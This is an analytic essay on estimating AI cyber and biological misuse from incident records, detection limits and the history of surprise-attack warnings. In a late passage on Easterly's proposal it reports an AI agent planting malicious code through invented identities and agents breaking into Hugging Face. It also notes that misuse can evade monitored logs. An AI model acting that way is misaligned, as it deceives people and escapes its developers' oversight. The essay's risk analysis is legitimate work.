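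Analysts can use the statistical rule of three to put an upper limit on an event's rate. If the event has not happened in T years, its rate is at most about 3/T a year, at 95% confidence. The rule assumes that events are independent and have a constant rate r, so the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when rT is about 3. Three years without an event are therefore compatible with a rate of up to one a year, and ten years with up to 0.3. These figures assume that every event is detected. If only 30% are, three years without a detected event are compatible with up to 3.3 events a year.

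The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is a bad assumption when models are improving, because the early years are evidence about weaker models. If the rate had doubled every year, three years without a reported event would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.7 events a year in the third year and 3.4 in the fourth. An analyst who counts only the two months since a much better model came out can rule out very little, since two months without a reported event are consistent with a rate of up to 18 a year.

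### Who would notice

The chance of detection depends on who is looking and what they can see. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 essay, goes through six sources of information about attackers' use of AI.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of companies that run models | What an attacker asked for and what the model did | Models on attackers' own machines; most of an attack that is split between providers |
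| Forensics after an attack | Traces of AI in malware, system logs or the attacker's servers | Attacks that nobody reports or examines closely; AI use that leaves no trace |
| Criminal forums and markets | Which tools criminals want and what they will pay | Skilled groups, which rarely talk there |
| Public attack tools | A minimum for what attackers can do | Private tools |
| Defenders' own use of AI | Whether models can find weaknesses in real systems | What attackers do; results that companies keep private |
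| Tests of models | What a model can do under known conditions | What attackers do; usually, the effect of live defenders |

Public tools, defenders' findings and tests are mainly evidence of capability, so anyone who reports "no sign of misuse" is relying almost entirely on logs, forensics and forums.

Provider logs give the clearest view of misuse, because they can contain the whole exchange between an attacker and a model. But each company sees only its own service and chooses what to publish. The largest gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing any requests. According to the essay, attackers are likely to leave hosted services if downloadable models become about as good for the money, if safeguards on hosted models become too strict, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

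Attackers may already be moving to models that nobody monitors. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked the falling cost of attacks to public hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply access to hosted models. If a company tightens its safeguards and then finds less misuse in its logs, it can't tell from the logs alone how many attackers gave up and how many moved to an unmonitored model.

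Forensic investigators can find evidence of AI use by attackers who run their own models, but only after an attack, and only if the victim calls them in. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. If investigators recognised the use of AI in half of the reported AI-assisted attacks, each AI-assisted attack would have about a 7.5% chance of being identified as one. With thirty such attacks, the chance of identifying at least one would be about 90%, assuming they were independent. Monitoring this patchy would therefore probably reveal a common practice, but it would usually miss a rare one.

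Investigation also takes time. A South Korean company that reported a breach in September 2026 had still heard nothing from the authorities by December, according to 최 (2026), in *두 달 전 신고했는데 조사 시작도 안해* ("Reported two months ago, and the investigation hasn't even started"). The state internet security agency takes one to four months on average to establish the cause of a breach and help prevent another. Reports to the agency rose from 1,142 in 2022 to 2,383 in 2025, while the staff who analyse them grew from 25 to 37. Any record of attacks is therefore likely to understate the number in its most recent months.

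Forums are the weakest of these sources. The essay cites a study of criminals' conversations from the first seven months of 2025, which found that the criminals generally doubted AI was much use for cyberattacks. The study covered only people willing to discuss crime online, and the models they were discussing are now badly out of date.

### How use developed in hacking

Hacking has a much fuller public record than biology, so it can show how quickly use follows capability. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, has five confirmed cases from February 2024 in which state-linked groups used ChatGPT. In all five, the AI assisted a human. In the autumn of 2025, attacks carried out by an AI system on its own still seemed some way off. The security technologist Bruce Schneier described the results of early experiments as "not zero, but they're not great" in Transformer's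 *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*.

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code. The AI automated 80–90% of the tactical hacking work and the attackers breached several organisations, according to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). The targets included governments and critical infrastructure in more than one country. People still set up and directed the operation.

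Google, which also tracks hackers, described attackers in the same period, late 2025, as only "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents to support their malware and tools. The two companies could both have been right, because Anthropic had the logs of the service the attackers used, while Google had its own logs and the traces it found elsewhere. Anyone relying on Google's account alone would have concluded that this kind of attack had not begun.

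In June 2026, Anthropic published a broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these components together because multiplying them, as in Singer's formula, would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

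The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most people used Claude for preparation, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to spread through a network after breaking in, but those accounts had higher scores on average. This sort of work during an attack also became more common over the year.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but their sample can't show this because Anthropic chose these accounts for having enough detail to analyse. The shift from preparation towards live attacks is the more convincing result. However, all 832 accounts belonged to people who used a monitored service and were caught.

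By the spring of 2026 Google was describing a "shift toward autonomous attack orchestration". In September it reported that a criminal had used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what Google's analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers had connected several AI agents into a system that monitored security updates to widely used software, identified the flaws the updates fixed, and attacked through those flaws. Data from the victims suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and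 education websites. Although the attack was automated, people built the system and presumably chose its purpose.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's evidence came from a server the hackers had left exposed. The server held stolen data and the configuration of the system, which one comment described as a pilot. A more careful group could have run the same attack without leaving this evidence. The system also combined leading commercial models with models on the hackers' own machines, so no single AI company would have had a complete record of the attack. This is the first such attack the public knows about, but earlier ones may well have happened.

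Other agencies reported wider use in the same month. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one public tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. On 24 November the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, based on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors.

### Counting the reports

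*AI Hacking Incidents* puts numbers on this history. It is the work of the security writer Daniel Miessler, who introduced it in Miessler (2026), *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, together with a list of 154 open-source attack tools that use AI. The record had 289 incidents on 17 November 2026:

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did some or all of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
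| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

At the 2026 rate, a full year would bring about 200 reports, or two and a half times the total for 2025. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that these are counts of published reports, so they measure what people noticed and wrote up. If reporting had become twice as thorough, a 25% rise in actual attacks would produce the same increase. Incident databases generally have this weakness. MIT's *Incident overview* notes that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

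The change in the last column is harder to explain by better reporting alone, because closer attention should also turn up more cases of AI as an assistant. Press coverage could still exaggerate the trend, since an autonomous attack makes a better story than a well-written scam email. The evidence for each case also varies. In the record, 146 cases are graded as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The record also includes frauds with faked voices and video calls, which many people would not call hacking.

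The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries who use AI in 2025 than in 2024, while Miessler's total roughly tripled. Neither count reliably measures the number of attacks.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics generally accept that attackers use AI but doubt that it has changed much. In the spring of 2026, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argued that AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people, but was not producing new kinds of malware at scale, and that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational". Its typical case was a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to do far more than they could have done alone, but directed every stage.

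The claim about autonomy is out of date. The 2026 record already includes attacks that AI carried out on its own, and Google has described one in detail. The claim that the methods are familiar has held up much better. Google found that intruders were still relying on stolen passwords and on systems that nobody had updated. When updates for two flaws were released in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. According to Martin, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, and that good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

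The NCSC's remark is easy to overinterpret. In the same statement, the agency credits the tools with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. These advantages can make an existing capability worth using for some attackers for the first time. The gang in the earlier example loses an average of $2,000 per attempt. If AI cut the cost of each attempt from $5,000 to $500, the gang would instead gain an average of $2,500, without learning any new techniques. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI probably won't change attackers' goals much but will very likely let them pursue those goals faster and on a larger scale.

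Another sceptical argument is that cyberattacks have not done much harm by the standards of global catastrophes, as John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out in 2025. NotPetya, possibly the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost about $10 billion, and other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions. This is a useful base rate (how often, or how badly, comparable events have turned out), and the accounts of the November 2026 attacks describe nothing close to NotPetya. But it comes from years when a sophisticated attack required a skilled team, so, like the rule of three, it may not hold when models improve. Halstead also thought that a catastrophic attack would require very high capability. That view was reasonable in 2025 but is much harder to defend after GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest range.

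The NCSC may be changing its view. About a week after the remark about no new capability, it told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes their calculation of risk. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the tools attackers had in November and the second is about what the best models can now do.

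### From test to use

The record allows a rough estimate of that gap for one capability. In April 2026 a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company without human help. Google said it had first seen attackers automate the whole process in the quarter before its November report, so the gap between test and use was about four to seven months.

The comparison is loose because the hackers attacked websites, while AISI's test involved a company network. The hackers also probably used a different model, since Anthropic had given only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that passed the test. The estimate rests on a single case, though public tools provide a second, also imperfect, data point. Help Net Security, where Markovic is managing editor, estimated that ARTEX took three months to go from a security-testing tool to a staple among attackers.

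The lag disappears when measured from a different starting point. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 came at least five months before any model completed the AISI range. The test required a model to do everything alone, whereas the spies could step in whenever the AI got stuck. A model that fails the test may therefore already be useful to a skilled team, and evaluators who wait for a model to pass an end-to-end test before looking for misuse could start too late.

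Recorded lags are also biased towards short ones, because a lag can only be measured for a capability that somebody has used. If attackers ignored ten dangerous capabilities and adopted one within five months, the only recorded lag would be five months. That would be a poor forecast for the next capability, though it would still show that adoption can be that fast.

Despite these problems, the estimate helps in deciding how long to wait before treating a lack of reported attacks as reassuring. If attackers took four to seven months to match what GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's December 2026 results, they would do so between April and July 2027. Investigators might need another one to four months to work out what had happened. On those assumptions, the lack of public reports of such attacks in February 2027 would be almost no evidence that the capability will stay unused.

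### Why biology may be different

A lag of several months in hacking probably doesn't carry over to biological weapons. Criminals already attack companies for money every day, so they have an immediate use for a better tool. They can try it on many targets and lose little when it fails. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has no comparable market, needs materials and a laboratory, and may spend months on one attempt. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which few beginners finished the core tasks with or without a model, also suggests that practical work would slow adoption. The lag could be several years, or the capability might never be misused.

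The absence of reported misuse is also weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, because serious biological attempts were rare before AI. Suppose there used to be one serious attempt every ten years, and AI might have raised that to three. The chance of four years without an attempt would be 67% at the old rate and 30% at the new one. After four such years, an analyst who first thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher rate a probability of about 31%, even if every attempt would have become known. In hacking, a tripling would be hard to miss because attacks are constant.

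Some attempts would also go undetected. A biological attack that made hundreds of people ill would almost certainly attract investigators, but they might take years to rule out a natural outbreak, as they did after the accidental leak in Sverdlovsk. They might never learn whether the attackers had used a model. A group that failed in private, as Aum Shinrikyo did for years, would leave no victims and perhaps no record. The absence of a known mass-casualty attack is therefore good evidence that nobody has succeeded on that scale, but it shows little about how many people are trying.

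Company logs are the most likely place to find such attempts early. Anthropic used its logs to find the five cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. But company logs don't show what people do with downloaded models, and biology lacks the large industry of investigators who examine computer break-ins. Before the first fully automated cyberattack, there were scores of hacking incidents that were minor, clumsy and easy to detect, and each was a chance to notice the trend. There may be no similar series of small incidents to learn from before a large biological attack.

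## Why surprise attacks succeed despite warnings

Governments often receive warnings of an attack and are surprised anyway. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses the scholar Thomas Mahnken's chain of steps to show where a warning can fail. The enemy does something, which intelligence collectors either notice or miss. Analysts interpret what the collectors found, correctly or not. Leaders then decide whether to act, and those who act may still do the wrong thing. Separating belief from response is useful because a leader can believe a warning and still do nothing.

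### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of evidence of what was coming ("signals"), but that it reached them mixed with a mass of irrelevant and misleading material ("noise"). The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack had shown which ones mattered. On this account, the collectors mostly did their job, and the warning failed when analysts had to interpret the evidence. Forty years later, the commission on the September 2001 attacks cited the book to draw parallels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

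Even accurate evidence could act as noise. On 27 November the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Navy analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya. Japan did invade Malaya, within hours of bombing Pearl Harbor, but the evidence about Malaya had drawn attention away from Hawaii.

The Japanese fleet crossed the Pacific in radio silence while stations on land sent false radio messages. An American intelligence officer assumed that the silent aircraft carriers were still in home waters. Carriers in port are normally silent too, so the silence was evidence of an attack only to the extent that it was more likely before an attack than at other times. About an hour before the first bombs fell, radar operators on Oahu reported a group of approaching aircraft. The duty officer took them for American bombers due from the mainland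 and told the operators to ignore them.

Secrecy made things worse. The Army's commander in Hawaii knew about the Navy's warning, but he had orders to tell as few people as possible, and his intelligence staff never received it. The Navy also withheld from the staff the fact that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the Navy had already imagined this attack. Copple notes that American war games began with a Japanese carrier raid on Pearl Harbor, and that an admiral in Hawaii had warned of an air strike a year earlier. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, Northridge blames a false picture of the Japanese. Foreign observers in China had seen capable Japanese soldiers and airmen, but many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and that their pilots' eyesight was too poor for bombing. They also reasoned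 that Japan would not start a war with the United States because it could not win.

Northridge also describes a university professor who predicted on 5 December, from newspapers and his own knowledge of Asia, that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would raid Hawaii. The prediction was impressive, but nobody knows how many other people made equally confident ones that month and were wrong. Hindsight makes it hard to judge what anyone should have seen. Wohlstetter (1965) wrote in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that, less than three years after the Cuban missile crisis, recalling its atmosphere was almost as hard as recreating the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

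The commanders in Hawaii could have acted on the information they had, but they waited for something clearer. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a decision problem in which an analyst must choose between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people tend to respond to a crisis only once they are certain it has come, by which time it is usually too late. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage.

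### What Israel thought Egypt needed

In 1973, Israel's analysts used a theory they called "the Concept" to decide which evidence to look for. According to the theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields, and he thought its air force would not be ready before the winter.

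The Egyptians had also concluded that their air force was too weak to attack Israeli airfields, so they planned a ground crossing of the Suez Canal that did not depend on it. Israel had correctly judged that Egypt's air force was weak, but did not foresee that Egypt would plan around this weakness.

Egypt also gave the Israelis an innocent explanation for what they saw. Since the late 1960s its army had held a yearly exercise near the canal that simulated an invasion, and Israel had become used to troops arriving each autumn. About a week before the war Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and it then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had counted on 48 hours' notice to call up its own reserves, but on the morning of 6 October, the day the war began, it ordered only a partial call-up.

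Someone evaluating an AI model could make a similar mistake by concluding that a certain attack requires a laboratory skill that models can't supply, and then watching only for improvement in that skill. An attacker who knows the skill is missing has a reason to look for a plan that doesn't need it.

### The advantage of an implausible plan

Michael Handel thought that an attack's riskiness could make it safer, a paradox Wirtz quotes in *Theory of Surprise*: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems ..." Surprise appeals most to the weaker side because it briefly removes the opponent's ability to fight back. The stronger side judges the same plan by how it would go against an alert defence, so it finds the plan absurd and does not prepare for it.

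Suppose a bold attack has an 80% chance of success against an unprepared defender and a 5% chance against a prepared one. A conventional attack has a 70% chance against an unprepared defender and 40% against a prepared one. If the defender has a 10% chance of being prepared for the bold attack and a 90% chance for the conventional one, the bold attack succeeds about 73% of the time and the conventional one only 43%. The attacker should therefore choose the bold attack, even though it looks like the worse plan. The same logic applies to Brown and Cox's example of an attacker who exploits the defender's ranking.

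The effect of surprise usually wears off quickly. In September 2001, the passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned by phone what was happening and stopped the hijackers, who were too few to control people who fought back.

Attackers can misjudge their own plans. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts dismissed reports that the Vietnamese Communists hoped to start a popular uprising in the South, because they didn't expect the southerners to revolt. They were right about the southerners, but the Communists attacked anyway. Showing that a plan would fail therefore doesn't show that nobody will try it. People who overestimate how much a chatbot can help them may attempt things that an expert would consider hopeless.

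Axelrod (1979) gives another reason why an enemy's past behaviour can mislead. Using a means of surprise usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Leaders may therefore be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are highest. For AI, this makes the absence of recorded misuse weaker evidence of safety. Someone who had found a reliable way around a model's safeguards might save it for one important attack, and the logs would show no sign of it until then.

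### Can't, so won't

Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack, known as Jericho Wall. Officials in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative", according to Copple. They thought that Hamas could not carry out the plan and that Israel's likely response made it implausible. An inquiry by the Israeli army, published in 2025, found that the army had misjudged Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities.

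Mistakes about capability and intent appeared together in all three cases:

| Attack | Mistake about capability | Mistake about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japan's forces were no match for America's | Japan would not start a war it could not win |
| Egypt, 1973 | An attack required stronger air power and more missiles | Egypt would wait until it had them |
| Hamas, 2023 | The plan was too sophisticated for Hamas | Fear of Israel's response would restrain Hamas |

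In each case people inferred intent partly from capability. They thought the enemy could not succeed and so would not try. A mistake about capability could then lead to a mistake about intent, and the two wrong estimates would seem to support each other.

In Handel's paradox, the victim thinks an attack is too difficult for the enemy to attempt and so doesn't prepare for it, which makes the attack easier. Israel's "Concept" before the 1973 war also tied intent to capability, by assuming that Egypt would not attack until it had certain weapons, such as long-range bombers. Noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading information, can hide evidence of both capability and intent. A low estimate of how many people would misuse an AI model can contain the same mistake if it is based on how hard the attack was before the model was available.

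### Why repeated alarms stop working

Repeated false warnings make people less responsive to later ones, an effect known as the *cry-wolf syndrome* (Kam, cited in Wirtz). In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely than they did that October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that after this mistake he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) reports that he was therefore unable to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

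Some loss of trust after false alarms is reasonable. Suppose a warning service is equally likely to be good or poor, and an attack follows 60% of a good service's alarms but only 10% of a poor one's. The first alarm then implies a 35% chance of attack. After three alarms with no attack, a leader should put the chance that the service is good at only about 8%, so a fourth alarm implies a 14% chance of attack.

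This assumes that the alarms did not affect the enemy. If leaders mobilised after each one and this always deterred an attack, the quiet that followed would not be evidence against the service, and the fourth alarm would deserve as much attention as the first. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim as saying that a warning that makes the attacker cancel also makes the prediction false and discredits the analysts who made it. Leaders rarely know whether an enemy changed his mind or never meant to attack, so they can't tell how much less they should trust the service.

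A single dramatic error can also damage trust for decades. American agencies warned in detail that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, but France and Germany were not convinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) attributes much of the French and German doubt to the false estimate two decades earlier that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

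Someone who denies every warning of war can be right almost every year. Betts retells a story about a British official who worked at the Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and he denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His two errors would have been the world wars, and he would have been right in about 96% of years.

### Leaders who hear a warning and do not act

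Betts blames most of these disasters less on missing information than on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that collectors seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and decision makers most often do. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning that Germany would invade in 1941 but thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Hitler.

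If Betts is right, better intelligence has a limited effect. Suppose collectors notice an attack being prepared 90% of the time, analysts interpret the evidence correctly 80% of the time, leaders believe the analysts 30% of the time, and leaders who believe them respond well 80% of the time. All four steps succeed about 17% of the time. Perfect collection would raise that to 19%, while doubling the chance that leaders believe the analysts would raise it to 35%.

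The evidence is mixed for Betts's ranking, which blames decision makers more often than analysts. In 1973 the head of Israeli intelligence himself believed the mistaken theory that Egypt was not ready to attack, so the warning was already weak when it reached the politicians. Leaders who received warnings were reluctant to mobilise because it would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. A list of correct warnings that leaders rejected also omits the false warnings they rightly rejected.

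The September 2001 attacks are a better example of a failure to respond. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA, concluded from the public record that intelligence officers had given strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that many responsible officials had received and believed it. Studies had already recommended stricter screening of airline passengers, more cooperation between agencies and tighter enforcement of immigration law, but the government did not take measures equal to the threat. Davis mentions the "inconvenient warning", which leaders accept but are unwilling to act on because of the political and economic consequences.

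US leaders may not have fully believed the warnings before 9/11. The Hoover Institution's *Truth to Power* notes that the 9/11 Commission described a conventional wisdom that Osama bin Laden was dangerous but posed no radically new threat. Leaders can believe that a group wants to attack and still underestimate how much harm it can do. Ikani adds that the government had built its security policy around missile defence, so it was not receptive to warnings about terrorists.

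Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett go further than Davis. According to Copple, they found that American intelligence gave unambiguous warnings of the Korean War, the Tet offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials did not widely recognise these warnings because they conflicted with the policies those leaders were pursuing. In this explanation, the mistake may have little to do with either capability or intent.

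Their claim is probably too strong for Korea. The Korea Society (2021) summarises an article by Jonathan Corrado, who found that other analysis contradicted the warnings of Chinese intervention, and that analysts' bias and political pressure made each other worse. A warning can look unambiguous when a historian reads it without the other reports in the file. Copple describes a group of American officers who spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She advises making military plans that can work when warning is ambiguous.

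Betts is pessimistic about remedies too. Preparing for the worst case, appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies and rewarding analysts for accuracy either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems. American officials made opposite mistakes before two crises, and a rule that corrected either one would have encouraged the other. Before the 1973 war, they ignored signs of war because analysts had concluded in finished reports that it was unlikely. Before the 1974 crisis in Cyprus, they paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis.

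After the 1973 war, Israel considered reforms that included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts points out that the United States already had equivalents, yet its agencies had also failed to foresee the war. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, also called for more dissent among analysts. Copple thinks the same institutional faults had returned by 2023. This is some evidence for Betts's view that such reforms decay, though nobody can count the surprises the reforms prevented in the meantime.

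### Attacks that somebody stopped

Most research on surprise attacks begins with those that succeeded. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared them with attacks that intelligence helped to foil. He found that general strategic warning was seldom enough to prevent an attack. In the foiled cases, leaders had tactical warning specific enough to act on and were receptive to it.

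Japan surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, but failed when it tried to ambush the fleet near Midway six months later, in June 1942. American intelligence had discovered the plan, and the US Navy won decisively. But American leaders were also more receptive to warnings, because they had just learned what Japanese carriers could do. Since both the information and the leaders' receptiveness had improved, we can't tell from Midway alone which mattered more. Researchers also tend to judge how receptive leaders were after they know what the leaders did, which makes it hard to test whether receptiveness explains leaders' decisions.

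Davis draws nearly the opposite practical lesson. He thinks some tactical surprise is inevitable, so strategic warning has to persuade governments to prepare before they know the details. A homeowner doesn't know when a burglar will come but can still fit good locks, outdoor lights and an alarm. Dahl's evidence is about how to stop a particular attack, whereas Davis is trying to limit the damage from those that get through. Capability tests of AI models provide strategic warning. On Dahl's evidence, that would rarely be enough to stop an attack, but a hospital or a software company can still use it to decide what to fix first.

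### Degrees of failure

Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures because people apply these labels after the event and seldom define them. She separately grades how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning reached the people who could act, and how receptive those people were. Each grade can be a full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure.

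In a full success, analysts judge the threat accurately, and leaders receive the warning in time, understand it and consider what to do. In a near success, small errors or delays don't prevent effective action. In a moderate result, gaps or confusion narrow leaders' options, but they still do something. In a significant failure, the warning is vague or late and leads to little action. In a complete failure, no useful warning arrives in time, or leaders can't understand the warning they get or agree on a response.

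| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Britain | Significant failure: plans relied too heavily on influenza | Complete failure: agencies did not share information well | Significant failure: ministers delayed, partly to protect the economy |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success: agencies identified the hackers early | Significant failure: the FBI needed nine months to get the Democratic Party's full cooperation | Moderate: the White House listened but hesitated |
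| Russia's seizure of Crimea, 2014 | Moderate: European Union staff gave some accurate warnings | Near success: the warnings reached foreign ministers | Significant failure: many governments dismissed them as anti-Russian |

The grades show where changes might help. In the American case, hiring better analysts would have achieved little, because the FBI already knew about the hacking. When an agent phoned the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to report it, he reached a general help desk, and the employee who eventually took his warning wasn't sure he was really from the FBI.

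Ikani also calls US intelligence's warning to American leaders before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine a success, although the invasion went ahead. This is sensible, because intelligence officers can't control what Russia does. But she made all these judgements after the events, so hindsight can still affect them. All three cases in the table ended badly. Her scheme would be harder to apply if no attack followed a warning, since the analysts might have been wrong or their warning might have prevented the attack.

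### The comparison with the summer of 2001

Jen Easterly led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025. In her August 2026 Oman Observer article proposing a weekly council, she compares recent AI incidents with the warnings before the September 2001 attacks. She describes an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it, and a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The OpenAI agents took more than 17,000 actions, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that they were responsible. Neither incident did serious harm, which she thinks makes them easy to dismiss.

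The warning signs in 2001 included a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools and reports that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Easterly argues that the government had the information but nobody put it together in a way that would prompt action. In Davis's account, by contrast, officials already believed the general warning but failed to prepare.

Easterly's proposed council would bring together technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of downloadable and foreign models. Each week they would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true. A classified assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence and possible responses.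 It would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests, convene an emergency response or brief the president on the gravest risks. She thinks this would need no new agency or law.

Giving one person responsibility is the best part of the proposal, because Schelling's causes of surprise include dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. But the council could repeat the problems of earlier reforms. Betts warned that centres built to combine intelligence can reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of one of his later books.

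The comparison with 2001 is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight. Easterly also cites the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed warnings. Because she lists only disasters, her examples can't show how often similar warnings are followed by no disaster. If such warnings came before nine disasters and 90 periods without one, only one warning in 11 would have been followed by a disaster. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, and says her proposal doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. Even a one-in-11 chance might justify a weekly meeting, though it would be a weak reason to shut down a company.

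The 2001 reports also warned about people who meant to kill, whereas the AI incidents involved models doing things their developers had not intended. Those incidents are evidence of what models can do and how hard they are to control, but not of how many people want to misuse them. A council that reviewed only such incidents would learn little about human intent, so the intelligence officials would have to supply that information.

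A warning about a dangerous AI capability would also be one of many. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI capable of overwhelming government and business cyber defences was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In July, CNAS (2026) called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot. In August, more than 100 people signed an open letter about AI cyberattacks (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*). By September, experts were countering that established security controls can largely manage the threat (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

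The June warning looks more accurate in December than it did at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, and Google has reported an attack that AI ran from start to finish. But no known AI attack has overwhelmed a government's defences, and an official could reasonably remember the June warning as either a good forecast or a false alarm. The council would add 52 assessments a year, most of which would probably precede a quiet week. If each assessment recorded what the council expected, by when and how confidently, the official could later check how often the council had been right.

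## Indicator lists for the step from capability to use

Easterly's council would need to agree in advance on what to look for, or its members would mostly discuss that week's news. American intelligence agencies began making lists for this purpose in the late 1940s, when crises such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin led them to write down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. After North Korea's attack on the South surprised them in June 1950, they set up a joint Watch Committee to review the evidence every week. According to Grabo, the committee lasted 25 years.

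### From a list to a judgement

Analysts begin by asking what an adversary would have to do before it could act. An army that means to attack must at least supply its troops, move or alert them, and give the order. Analysts list these steps before there is a crisis. Some come from logic and long precedent, some from the adversary's military doctrine, and some from what it did in its last war. More specific entries are more useful to the people collecting information, so a list might replace "mobilisation" with a dozen things that happen when a country calls up its reserves.

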